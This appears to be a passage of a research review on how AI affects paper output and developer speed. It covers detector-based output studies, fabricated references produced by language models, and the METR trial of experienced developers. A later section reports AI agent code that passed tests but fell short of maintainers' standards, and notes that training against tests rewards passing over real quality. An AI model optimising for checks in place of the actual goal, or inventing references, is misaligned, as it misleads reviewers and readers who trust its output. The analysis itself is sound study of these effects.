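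Filimonovic and colleagues used a simpler detector. From 65 words that earlier studies had linked to AI text, they kept the twelve whose frequency had at least tripled between 2021 and 2025. They counted an author as AI-assisted if these words made up a larger share of the author's titles and abstracts after ChatGPT's release than before. They paired each AI-assisted author with one who had a similar record up to 2022 but no such increase. The AI-assisted authors published about 19% more than their counterparts in 2023, 42% more in 2024 and 72% more in 2025. At typical output, 72% is about half an extra article a year.

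The average standing of the journals rose by only about 1%. Each author's best journal of the year ranked 5% higher and their worst 3% lower, but publishing more papers widens that range by itself. Only the improvement in the best journal clearly remained after adjusting for the number of papers. As with preprints, output grew more in countries whose languages are very different from English (97% in 2025, compared with 57% in native English-speaking countries).

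The study uses ChatGPT's release as the starting date for everyone, which avoids the dating artifact in its earlier form, but a related bias may arise. Filimonovic and colleagues classify authors by the text they published after 2022 and measure their output over the same years. Suppose that an author never used the marker words before, and that each later abstract has a 30% chance of containing one whether or not AI helped. An author with one later paper would have a 30% chance of being classified as AI-assisted, while an author with four would have a 76% chance. The AI-assisted group would therefore have published more even if AI made no difference, and matching authors on their earlier output can't prevent that. The bias would also grow each year as the markers spread.

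It is hard to say how much of the 72% comes from this. Authors who already used some of the words are less affected, because for them the test compares rates. One of the study's checks weakens the link by looking for markers only in single-authored papers while still counting all of an author's papers. It gave a rise of 52% for 2025, which is still large but comes from a smaller and unusual group, people who published alone both before and after ChatGPT.

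Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* by estimating AI use from grant abstracts and then counting the papers each grant produced. At the National Institutes of Health, an increase in AI use from the 25th to the 75th percentile was associated with about 5% more papers, with no clear increase in highly cited ones. At the National Science Foundation, they found no relationship. They compared different grants held by the same researcher, which removes lasting differences between people. But someone who wrote a grant proposal without AI may well have used it for the papers, so the 5% could understate the association. The estimate also covers only the first year or two of each grant.

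### Machine learning itself

For machine learning, the evidence is much thinner. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), a thesis, compares papers in computer vision, machine learning and computational linguistics by how many preprints their first author posted that year. In all three fields, papers whose first author posted three or more showed more signs of AI use than papers whose first author posted two or fewer. AI could have raised output, but busy researchers may also have been quicker to use AI, or large, well-funded groups may have both published more and adopted AI sooner. The thesis doesn't compare output before and after AI use, so it can't separate these explanations.

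Computer scientists seem to use AI for writing more than researchers in other fields do. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 in five disciplines and found the largest shift toward AI-favored words in computer science. It also found that teams of coauthors in computer science have grown faster in Asia since 2022, which can inflate counts of papers per author. For example, if four researchers write four papers in pairs, each has two papers, but if all four sign every paper, each has four even though the total hasn't changed.

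In the social sciences, coauthorship explains only part of the rise. Filimonovic and colleagues estimate a 72% rise for 2025 with the number of coauthors held constant, and 79% without that adjustment. Single-authored papers also rose, by about 36% in 2025. Nobody has made the same adjustment for machine learning papers.

### Trials that measured writing

Randomly assigning access to AI would remove the doubt that arises when people choose whether to use it. The best-known trial, *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023), gave 453 professionals short writing tasks from their own occupations and let half of them use ChatGPT. On average, that half took 40% less time than the others, and graders rated their output 18% better.

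Those tasks were easier to hand to an AI than a research paper is, because participants received explicit instructions and nobody checked the facts in what they wrote. Noy expected the speed benefit to be smaller in real work "because you need to spend time fact-checking and writing the prompts" (quoted in MIT's *Study Finds ChatGPT Boosts Worker Productivity for Some Writing Tasks*). The trial left out much of one term in the break-even condition, c (the effort of instructing the AI and reviewing its work), and all of another, qL (the later loss from errors that slip through).

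Newer trials come closer to research writing but don't measure the time saved. Hazra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, recruited 300 people with a computer science background to edit abstracts for a mock conference. Some received the original abstract of a published paper and others a version by GPT-4o, and they competed for a bonus that depended on reviewers accepting the result. When participants weren't told the source of the text, they changed about 63 fewer characters in the AI versions, though those with doctorates edited the AI text more heavily. Reviewers accepted the two kinds at similar rates (71% for AI and 73% for human text, a difference well within chance). Everyone started from a finished draft, so the trial didn't measure how long it takes to write one.

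Ratkovic, Gschwend and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 22 early-career social scientists to work with GPT-4 or without AI during a three-day writing event in Mannheim (*Harnessing GPT for Enhanced Academic Writing*). *Lessons from an AI Sprint* (Wendering et al., 2025) reports benefits for the AI group. Both groups had the same three days, so any advantage showed up as better manuscripts, not time saved. With 22 people, a few strong writers in one group could change the result.

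*Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment, in which the team sent authors AI-written comments on about half of 31,000 preprints, chosen at random. Those papers had slightly more revisions in the following month, 0.044 per paper compared with 0.039 for the others. Among authors who had shown few signs of AI use, the comments also raised the AI share of their later abstracts from 14.2% to 15.0%. In principle, one could check whether authors who received comments later posted more papers, but an increase in AI use of less than one percentage point is too small to reveal a realistic effect on output.

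Economists have registered trials that would come closer to measuring AI's effect on paper output. Huang, Long and Pi (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Research Productivity*, planned to assign people to write with or without AI and to measure both efficiency and quality. Another trial in the AEA RCT Registry, where researchers record their designs in advance, will follow PhD students and junior economists for 24 months and count the papers they submit. But its control group has a general-purpose AI, so the trial will measure how much a specialized tool adds over an ordinary chatbot. In *AI in Writing*, a single researcher plans to randomly assign whole working papers to different ways of writing before starting them. That design resembles METR's for programmers and could measure how long a full paper takes, though only for one person.

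### From more papers to faster writing

Writing is only part of the work behind a paper, so the same arithmetic applies as for a kernel inside a larger program. Suppose that writing takes up a share w of the time spent on each paper and that AI saves a fraction r of the writing time. If total hours and everything else stay the same, output rises by

1/(1 − wr) − 1.

The table shows how much writing time AI would have to save to explain several of the estimates on its own. The writing shares are only illustrations.

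| Rise in papers | Writing time saved, if writing is 30% of the work | Writing time saved, if writing is 50% of the work |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 22% | 13% |
| 13% | 38% | 23% |
| 36% | 88% | 53% |
| 72% | impossible | 84% |

If writing is 30% of the work, even instant writing would raise output by only 43%. The corrected arXiv estimate of 13% is much easier to believe, because a 40% saving in writing time, as in Noy and Zhang's trial, would raise output by 14%. The agreement could be a coincidence, but faster writing could account for a rise of that size. A 72% rise is hard to explain this way unless writing takes up at least 42% of the time.

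Researchers can exceed this limit only by writing up a backlog of finished results, which they often have. Nearly all the remaining work on those projects is writing, so faster writing can produce a burst of papers until the backlog is gone. A lasting rise of 72% would have to come from something else.

AI may also have sped up the research itself. Filimonovic and colleagues found that by 2025 output had risen by 97% among authors in coding-intensive subfields and by 62% among those in writing-intensive ones. If AI had helped only with prose, the writing-intensive group should have gained more. Code is also easier to check than prose, so this result fits the verifiability account better than it fits the anomaly. But the coding-intensive group had only 2,122 researchers, and a single article in a relevant journal was enough to put someone in it. The study also has no data on what anyone used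 AI for. In the preprint data, Kusumegi and colleagues found that AI adopters began to cite more books and more recent work, which suggests that AI had changed how they searched the literature as well as how they wrote.

Authors may also put less work into each paper. *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology in science* (Duede, Gross and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show why faster work encourages this. If a paper takes ten weeks, an extra week of refinement uses time that could have produced a tenth of another paper. If AI cuts the ten weeks to five, that extra week could have produced a fifth. Researchers who want to use their time well will therefore stop refining sooner. The model also predicts that researchers become less selective about what to publish when AI mainly helps them publish data they already have. In both cases,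 output grows by more than faster writing alone would explain.

Little direct evidence so far suggests that papers have become less substantial. The social scientists' extra articles appeared in journals of about the same standing, and Bekkerman and colleagues found that the average numbers of tables and figures per paper kept growing after 2022. Neither measure would detect a paper with the usual number of tables but less thought behind them. The extra papers from NIH grants brought no clear increase in highly cited work, which is at least compatible with papers becoming less substantial.

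### How secure the anomaly is

Researchers who write with AI probably publish more than they otherwise would, since the association appears in different fields, with different detectors, and in designs that rule out the dating artifact. The size of the increase is far less certain. For arXiv outside the core AI fields, 7% to 25% is a more defensible range than the original 36%. That range describes people who used the models of 2023 and early 2024, which were much weaker than current ones. The larger figures for 2025 may partly reflect better models and wider use, but they also come from the study whose classification depends most on how much people publish.

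All this is weak evidence about writing time. None of the trials timed researchers writing a full paper with and without AI, and machine learning lacks even a before-and-after estimate of output. The strongest direct measurement is still the 40% of the time saved on short professional texts in 2023. A similar saving on drafting papers would be an anomaly for anyone who expects AI to help little with work that no program can check. It would be a much smaller anomaly for Karpathy's version of the account, because Karpathy claims only that such work lags behind. A rise of 7% to 25% in total output doesn't contradict that claim.

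## Why can writing speed up when its quality is hard to check?

Judging a paper's merit takes months, but an author who uses AI mostly has to judge smaller things, such as whether a sentence still means what the author intended. Writing a paper involves at least four tasks, which differ in what the author can check the text against.

| Task | What the author can check the text against | What remains hard to check |
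|---|---|---|
| Polishing sentences | The author's own earlier version | Small shifts in meaning |
| Describing methods and results | Code, notes and data | Whether a reader could repeat the work |
| Surveying the literature | Databases and the cited papers | Whether important papers are missing |
| Making the argument | The author's own judgment | Whether the conclusion follows and matters |

Polishing text is the easiest of the four tasks to check, and it is a common use of AI in research. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 94 researchers. Of the 75 who said they used AI, 74 used it to polish text, including 22 who used it on almost every sentence. The verifiability account can explain why polishing got faster, but the other three tasks need more explanation.

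### Four ways to save time

In the terms of the break-even condition, the change in completion time is

(c + qL)/H − p.

Suppose that an author needs 60 minutes to write a passage alone. Instructing the AI and reading its draft takes 24 minutes. The author accepts half of the drafts and writes the passage alone when a draft is rejected. One draft in ten is a false pass, with an error that later adds 60 minutes of work, or 6 minutes per draft on average. As a fraction of the time needed alone, the change in total time is (24 + 6)/60 − 0.5 = 0, so using AI takes as long as writing alone. Four explanations for faster writing each change one of these numbers.

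| Explanation | What changes | Change in completion time |
|---|---|---|
| Models learned to write acceptable prose without an automatic checker | p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 | −30% |
| Authors can check a draft against what they already know | c falls from 24 to 12 minutes | −20% |
| Other people bear the cost of errors | The author's share of L falls from 60 minutes to 0 | −10% |
| The author writes slowly without AI | H rises from 60 to 120 minutes | −25% |
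| All four together | | −70% |

The numbers show that writing could speed up a lot even if nobody could check a paper's merit any faster. But they are invented, so we can't use them to judge which explanation matters most.

### Learning prose without an automatic checker

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of existing text, including many papers. Developers then ask people which of two answers they prefer and train the model to produce answers like the preferred ones. Neither step needs a program that can separate good paragraphs from bad ones. Karpathy considers imitation a weaker way to learn than training on automatic rewards, but imitation may be enough for writing because there is so much prose to learn from.

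Imitation should teach a model what a good paper looks like more reliably than it teaches the facts. Fabricated references are a clear example. When Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science, between 14% and 95% of the references were fabricated, depending on the model, although they looked normal. The fabrication rate rose from 28% for references dated 2000 to 99% for those dated 2025, presumably because the models had seen little text about the newest papers.

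If this explanation is right, authors should accept AI drafts more often for passages with many precedents, such as a standard introduction, than for descriptions of something new. Liang, Zhang and colleagues found some support for this in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, which analyzed more than a million papers. By September 2024, AI had substantially modified an estimated 23.0% of sentences in computer science abstracts that closely resembled another abstract, compared with 18.7% in more distinctive ones. However, their further checks suggest that this gap arose because AI use made abstracts more alike, not because authors used AI more in crowded research areas. A better test would record which drafts authors keep. If they kept AI descriptions of unfamiliar methods as often as AI introductions, that would count against the explanation.

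### Checking a draft against what the author knows

An author who ran an experiment knows which data it used and how it came out. They can read an AI-written paragraph about it in a minute or two and will probably notice a wrong number. The author can make this check, which a reviewer can't, long before anyone knows whether the paper is any good.

In computer science papers, Liang and colleagues found more AI-modified text in abstracts, introductions, related work and conclusions than in methods and experiments. From the argument above, one would expect the reverse, with the most AI text in the sections where authors know the facts best.

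Part of this pattern still fits. Abstracts and conclusions mostly restate things the author already knows. A methods section is full of details that only the author knows, and explaining them to a chatbot can take as long as writing the section. That explanation counts toward c, which includes instruction as well as checking. Related work fits less well, because authors often haven't read all the papers they discuss.

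Newer tools allow a stricter test of whether AI is useful to authors because its text is easy to check. An agent that can read the author's code and results needs much less instruction, so if this explanation is right, AI text should by now have spread to methods and experiments sections. If it hasn't, the explanation is probably wrong.

If the explanation is right, errors should also be more common where authors know less. Zhao, Wang and colleagues found this pattern in references in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026). When an arXiv paper had apparently fabricated references, its last author had 62% fewer earlier publications than the last authors on comparable papers. Larger teams also had fewer fabricated references, perhaps because someone on the team was more likely to know the field. But inexperienced authors and small teams may simply be less careful.

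### Authors who write slowly

AI can save more time for people who are slow without it, as with the newcomer and the expert. This would help explain why estimated output rose most among authors who probably write in a second language.

In health informatics, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026, *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*) analyzed 69,209 papers and found that those classified as AI-assisted more often had first authors at institutions outside English-speaking countries. This suggests who uses AI but doesn't show how much time it saves them. Liang and colleagues mention that AI detectors may be less reliable for non-native English writers, so the classifier could have produced part of the difference.

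Inexperienced authors may also write slowly, whatever their first language. Zhao and colleagues report that from the years before 2023 to 2025, the output of arXiv authors with fabricated references grew 1.93 times as much as that of comparable authors. But many of those with fabricated references had published little before 2023, and people early in their careers usually go on to publish more anyway.

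On the same task with the same AI, slow writers should save a larger share of their time than fast ones. If both save the same share, the explanation fails. The explanation also assumes that slow writers can check the result quickly, but someone who struggles to write English may also struggle to notice that a polished sentence has changed its meaning. If both H and c double in the example, AI saves only 5% of the time instead of 25%.

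### Fabricated references at machine learning conferences

An author can also save time by not looking for errors. If the paper gets through anyway, reviewers and readers have to deal with the errors instead. Fabricated references are the best evidence that such errors get through, because anyone can look up whether a cited paper exists.

Xu and colleagues checked 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security. The share of papers with at least one invalid reference rose from an average of 0.89% in 2020 to 2024 to 1.61% in 2025. Not all of these errors come from AI. About a fifth of the invalid references pointed to real papers with badly wrong details, and 16 papers repeated one wrong title that probably came from a website's "cite" button.

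Other counts point the same way:

- At NeurIPS 2025, one of the largest machine learning conferences, the detection company GPTZero found 100 fabricated references in 53 of the 4,841 accepted papers it scanned. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, analyzed them and notes that three to five reviewers had read each paper. One reference even gave its author as "Firstname Lastname".
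- Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found fabricated references in nearly 300 papers from three computational linguistics conferences and their workshops in 2024 and 2025. Half were from EMNLP 2025, the most recent conference they studied.
- *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) compares the 2021 and 2025 proceedings of four computer science conferences. The number of untraceable references rose from none to 38. No paper disclosed using AI to generate citations, although all four conferences required authors to acknowledge AI use.

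Zhao and colleagues made the broadest estimate, using 111 million references from three preprint servers and a collection of biomedical journal articles. They measured the share of references they couldn't match to any known work and subtracted the share from before ChatGPT, which reflects ordinary mistakes and database gaps. The excess implies about 147,000 fabricated references in 2025. An estimated 79% of those submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who don't systematically check reference lists. When bioRxiv preprints with fabricated references later appeared in journals, 85% of those references remained.

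A quick check helps only if people make it, and many don't. In Xu and colleagues' survey, 92% of respondents held authors primarily responsible for accurate citations, but 41.5% admitted copying references without checking them. Of the 30 reviewers, 23 didn't check references thoroughly.

These studies don't show how much time authors saved by letting errors through. Xu and colleagues detected no invalid references in more than 98% of the papers they examined, even those from 2025, so skipping this one check can't explain a large speedup. Fabricated references are also the easiest errors to find. It is much harder to spot a real paper cited for something it doesn't show, and how often this happens is still unknown.

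### Making authors pay for errors

Some venues have begun to penalize authors. ICLR (2026) rejected every submission in which it confirmed a fabricated reference. Its software raised many false alarms, so at least three people checked each flagged paper. Even with this penalty, the organizers still do much of the checking.

Authors who post unchecked AI output on arXiv now risk a one-year suspension. CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that don't exist. Research integrity experts welcomed the policy but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

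Enforcement matters because a penalty changes what authors do only if they are likely enough to face it. Suppose checking a paper's references takes two hours, 5% of unchecked papers contain a fabricated one, and an author who gets caught loses 100 hours. An author who skips the check then loses 5d hours on average, where d is the chance that a fabricated reference is caught. An author who cares only about time will check if d is above 40%.

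Stricter penalties could test whether AI speeds up writing because authors leave errors to others. If so, authors should check more when a penalty is likely, and AI should then save them less time. If fabricated references disappear and authors still write just as fast, leaving errors to others explained little of the speedup.

### More submissions per reviewer

Even papers without errors take reviewers' time. ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026) reports that submissions to a reviewing system shared by several computational linguistics conferences rose from 10,518 in the January cycle to 17,087 in the May cycle. Qualified reviewers rose from 8,633 to 10,636, so submissions per reviewer went up by about 32%. The organizers lowered the requirements for reviewers and gave authors with several submissions more papers to review. They described the surplus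 submissions as mostly genuine research done in good faith.

The two cycles aren't perfectly comparable, because some cycles regularly attract more papers than others. But other conferences are growing fast too. ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions for 2026, and according to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), submissions for 2027 seem likely to exceed 60,000. About a fifth of the 2026 submissions had no author who would review other papers in return.

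AI is a plausible cause of this growth, but the counts don't establish that. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) makes this point about ICLR's figures and adds that they don't show whether any particular reviewer's load increased. A proper estimate would need data on assignments, reviewers' hours and the papers themselves. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) concludes from 230 publications and institutional records that reliable evaluation is now the bottleneck, because AI can speed up writing papers and reviews, but judging whether the science is sound still takes a lot of effort.

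Preprint servers have the same problem even without peer review. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, nearly twice as many as two years earlier. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that the September submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets. On October 1, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month as a stopgap. Submissions still rose 4% in October, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

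That doesn't prove the limit had no effect, since submissions might have risen even more without it. The limit also leaves open most ways of posting more papers. The blogger telescoper (2026) points out that it applies to the person who submits a paper, not all its authors, so coauthors can take turns submitting.

arXiv had already restricted papers that survey the literature. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reports that the server tightened its rules for computer science review articles after a flood of AI-generated ones. Such papers need no new experiments, so faster writing can raise their number much more.

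### The saving with reviewers included

Suppose that drafting a paper takes 60 hours without AI and 36 with it, the same 40% saving as in Noy and Zhang's trial of short professional texts. Suppose also that four reviewers each spend four hours on the paper. If AI-written papers take longer to review, perhaps because weak work is harder to spot in polished prose, the total time saved across drafting and review shrinks.

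| What the total includes | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting only | 60 | 36 | −40% |
| Drafting and four reviews | 76 | 52 | −32% |
| The same, but AI adds two hours to each review | 76 | 60 | −21% |
| The same, with two rounds of review | 92 | 84 | −9% |

In the second row, AI still saves 24 hours, but the total is larger, so the saving is a smaller share of it. AI adds work for reviewers only in the last two rows. With two rounds of review, the whole saving disappears if AI adds three hours to each review.

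The table compares the same paper written with and without AI. If AI also leads people to submit papers they would otherwise have abandoned, reviewers have to spend all the hours it takes to review those papers too. Whether that time is wasted depends on what the papers are worth.

Reviewers may also save time by using AI. ICLR ran two AI detectors on more than 75,000 reviews and told the senior reviewers in charge of each paper which reviews both had flagged as entirely AI-written. The total saving could be larger than in the table if AI helps reviewers reach equally good judgments faster, but more false passes may reach readers if it only helps them write reviews faster.

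### Is writing checkable for its author?

A defender of the verifiability account can reply that writing is checkable in the way its author needs. The author can judge within minutes whether a draft is clear and reports the work accurately, and so can save time even if the paper's scientific value is still unsettled.

This reply works well for polishing and for describing known results. It also fits Wei's view that preparatory work can make a task easier to check, since here the preparatory work is the research itself. But it implies that the same paragraph can be easy for its author to check and hard for a reviewer, so a defender of the account has to specify whose check counts. It also means abandoning part of the training explanation, because it allows AI to save time on prose that no automatic checker could score in training.

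The defender also has to apply the same standard to papers and kernels. When faulty kernels passed their tests, the defender argued that a task isn't really verifiable if its checker often accepts wrong work. An author who approves a fabricated reference after a quick read is also an unreliable checker. If quick approval is enough to make writing checkable, then GPU kernels were checkable too, even though their tests passed faulty ones. If the check has to be reliable, polishing text and describing results the author knows well still qualify. A literature survey qualifies only if someone reads the cited papers, which takes much of the time that AI was supposed to save. The paper's argument doesn't qualify, so a large, measured saving there, with no loss of quality, would be a real anomaly.

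## Why did AI slow experienced developers on code they knew?

AI seems to have sped up paper writing, even though a paper's merit is hard to check. But in a randomized trial that METR ran between February and June 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks in their own projects when they could use AI. Under the verifiability account, AI should have saved them time, because they could run the code and its tests within minutes and knew the projects well enough to predict most of what a reviewer would say. The result applies to the tools of early 2025, and METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI a year later.

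### How the trial worked

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects. On average, these developers had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 changes to its code. They listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on that task.

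When a coin flip assigned a task to the AI group, developers could use any AI tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI chat and agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks of about two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. For each task, they reported how long they worked before another developer reviewed the change and how long they then spent on corrections. The measured time therefore includes all their work until the change was ready to be added to the project, but not the wait for the reviewer.

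Becker and colleagues also asked outside experts to predict the result.

| Source | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% |
| The developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| The developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

### A slowdown or no effect?

METR's 95% confidence interval for the slowdown is +2% to +39%. Because the interval nearly reaches zero, the evidence that AI slowed these developers at all is only moderately strong. The evidence against a 24% saving is much stronger, and it matters more for the verifiability account than the exact size of the slowdown, because even zero effect would be surprising on work that is easy to check.

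The interval mostly reflects variation between tasks. It became somewhat wider when Becker and colleagues also accounted for which developers happened to take part. Three quarters of the developers were slower with AI, so a few extreme cases don't explain the average slowdown.

The raw averages show a larger slowdown of 34%, but the coin flips happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. Developers had forecast that those tasks would take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the others. Dividing 1.34 by 116/106 gives 1.22, close to the 1.19 from the full statistical model.

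### What the tests left out

Perhaps the work was harder to check than it looked. METR's *Research Update* (2025) examines this possibility using 18 tasks from two of the trial's projects. An AI agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each task alone. METR then ran the tests that the original developers had written for their own solutions. The agent had not seen these tests, and it passed them in 38% of its attempts.

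METR's staff also read 15 of the agent's solutions and judged that none was ready to be added to its project. Only four had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, three broke rules on formatting or data types, and two had other faults, such as hard-to-read code. One didn't do its main job correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a solution that had passed, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the original developers took per task. This is a rough guess, based on only four solutions and made by people who don't maintain the projects.

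A later study used actual maintainers and many more solutions. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed AI solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues in open-source software. They would have rejected about half of the 265 solutions that had passed the benchmark's tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their judgments. Some of the rejected solutions had poor style, while others broke other parts of the program or failed to fix the problem.

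The maintainers also reviewed failed solutions to 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid solution. Like the usual checks on GPU kernels, these tests produced many more false passes than false rejections.

Human review is also an imperfect check. The maintainers, who didn't know who had written each solution, accepted only 68% of a sample of human solutions that the projects had already adopted. They rated most of the rest as nearly ready, so the two reviews may have differed mainly over finishing touches. The comparison also puts the AI at a disadvantage, because it had no chance to revise its work after feedback, as a human contributor would. METR concludes only that the gap makes the slowdown slightly less surprising.

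Tests covered much less than reviewers demanded. But an experienced maintainer can see within minutes that a change lacks documentation or ignores the project's style, so the developers in the trial could still check this work fairly easily. They also seem to have fixed most problems before review. Corrections after review took an average of 15 minutes with AI and 9 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

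The gap in the tests may matter more for how models learn. Reinforcement learning against tests rewards code that passes, whether or not it has documentation or suits the project. A model trained this way may write working code that a maintainer still has to rewrite. In the break-even condition, poor checkability in training would then lower p, the share of AI outputs the developer can accept, even though each output is easy to check in use. This would make the result partly consistent with the verifiability account, but nobody has measured how much of the slowdown it explains.

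### Twenty-one possible causes

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown. They found evidence for five, unclear or mixed evidence on ten, and evidence against six. They warn that the trial was too small to compare subgroups reliably, and they call this part of the analysis speculative. The table lists the six causes they consider unlikely.

| Possible cause | Evidence against it |
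|---|---|
| AI tasks required an unfamiliar editor | Developers who used similar editors for both kinds of task were still 24% slower with AI |
| Developers ignored the coin flip | They used AI in 3 of 54 recorded tasks where it was forbidden, and used none in 16% of those where it was allowed |
| Developers left some tasks unfinished | Those who completed all their tasks were still 21% slower |
| Developers misreported their times | On the same tasks, screen recordings gave a slowdown of 25% and self-reports 24% |
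| The statistical model created the effect | Four other methods gave similar results |
| The AI models were out of date | Developers mostly used leading models of the time |

Several of the ten unclear causes concern skill with AI. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed about as much as the others. The slowdown didn't clearly shrink over the first 50 hours of use. The one developer known to have more than 50 hours of experience seemed to be about 25% faster with AI. But after publication, a second developer reported more than 100 hours of experience before the trial, and including that person's tasks brings the group's estimated speedup to about zero. Better methods might have helped, such as having the AI produce many solutions and choose the best, but the developers rarely used them.

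The slowdown may also reflect developers doing more on each task when they had AI, but the evidence for this is unclear. With AI, they wrote 47% more code relative to the forecast length of the task, though this could be chance, and longer code isn't necessarily more useful. Developers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks were slowed less than the others, which is the opposite of what this explanation predicts.

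The choice of people and tasks could also have affected the result. Developers who rely heavily on AI may have stayed out of the study because they didn't want to give it up for half of their work. METR asked participants to split large tasks into pieces of two hours or less, which may have suited either the AI or the experts. Participants also chose the order of their tasks after the coin flips and could have saved the AI tasks for when they were tired, though none reported doing this. Some said the experiment led them to use AI more than was sensible.

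The remaining possible explanations are the wait for AI output, poorer first drafts, and a preference for easier work over faster work. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, which suggests that they valued something about it. But a preference for easier work can't explain why they also believed they worked faster with it.

### Why the developers kept using AI

Over-optimism about AI is one of the five causes with supporting evidence. Nobody in the trial had to use AI. If developers wanted to finish quickly and could tell when AI would waste time, they would not have used it on those tasks, and the average effect would have been no worse than zero. So over-optimism explains why the developers used AI even when it slowed them down, but not why the work took longer with it.

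The developers could check whether their code worked but not whether AI had saved them time, because they never saw how long the same task would have taken without it. After using AI, they lowered their estimate of the time saved only from 24% to 20%.

Participants in an earlier experiment made the opposite error and underestimated the speedup. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reported a time saving of 56% from GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. Participants who had used it guessed that it had made them 35% more productive, and those who had only watched a one-minute video about it also guessed 35%, on average. Such estimates may therefore reflect what people expect of AI more than what happened when they used it.

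Quentin Anthony, one of the METR participants, trains AI models and was faster with AI in the trial. In Engineering Enablement's *Unpacking METR findings*, Anthony suggests that people overestimate the time AI saves because working with it is more fun than struggling with a bug alone, and they remember that it solved the problem but forget how long it took. Anthony also describes a sunk-cost trap: a developer who has spent 30 minutes trying to get a model to write the outline of a GPU kernel may spend another 30 minutes trying instead of starting from scratch. Anthony's remedy is to set a limit of, say, ten minutes, which caps c, the time spent instructing the AI and reviewing its output. Another participant, Philipp Burckhardt, conceded in a blog post quoted by Fortune that AI might have "hampered my efforts".

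The developers' forecasts were still useful for comparing tasks. Tasks they expected to take longer usually did, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual time. The developers also had some idea of where AI would help. Becker and colleagues found no slowdown on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least a third of the time, and the slowdown was larger on tasks with smaller predicted savings. The developers might have avoided much of the slowdown by using AI only where they expected it to save the most time.

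### Where the time went

The AI's low reliability is another of the five causes. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the outputs from Cursor's AI. They spent time on outputs they later threw away, and one reported wasting at least an hour on a problem before undoing everything and solving it by hand. Three quarters of the developers said they read every line of the code they accepted, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it.

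METR had people label 143 hours of screen recordings with what the developer was doing, to within about ten seconds. After discarding unusable recordings, Becker and colleagues analyzed 84 hours from 74 tasks, 44 of them with AI allowed. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it, and were idle a little more. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time, and waiting for it took 4%.

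These shares suggest that faster checking alone wouldn't have saved much time. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, including about 11 minutes of reviewing and cleaning up the AI's code and about 5 of waiting for it. Without any of that, the task would still take about 103 minutes. The AI evidently saved too little of the remaining work to make up for the time spent on prompts and failed attempts.

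This calculation is rough. The 9% leaves out time spent testing AI code, because the labels put all testing in a separate category. METR's labelers also started with the shorter recordings, and the slowdown on the recorded tasks may not have been exactly 19%. Even so, only a large error would turn the result into the 24% saving the developers had expected.

### What the developers knew and the AI didn't

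Familiarity with the code is the third cause supported by evidence. In the later part of the trial, developers rated their experience with each type of task and how much they would need to look up. AI slowed them more on tasks they knew well and on those they could do from memory. One developer who was new to Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when someone records a change, estimated the task would have taken three more hours without AI. Another said no agent could outperform the dedicated maintainer of a specialized part of the code.

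These ratings compare types of task, not projects. Every participant knew their project well, so the trial can't show how they would have done with AI on one they had never seen.

The fourth cause is unwritten context, or knowledge that developers use but have never put in the code or its documentation. For example, a maintainer may know that an odd-looking line has to stay because some users still have data in an old format. An AI that sees only the code may remove the line. Participants said the AI behaved like a new contributor and often put its changes in the wrong place. One said it is very hard to put all this knowledge in a prompt.

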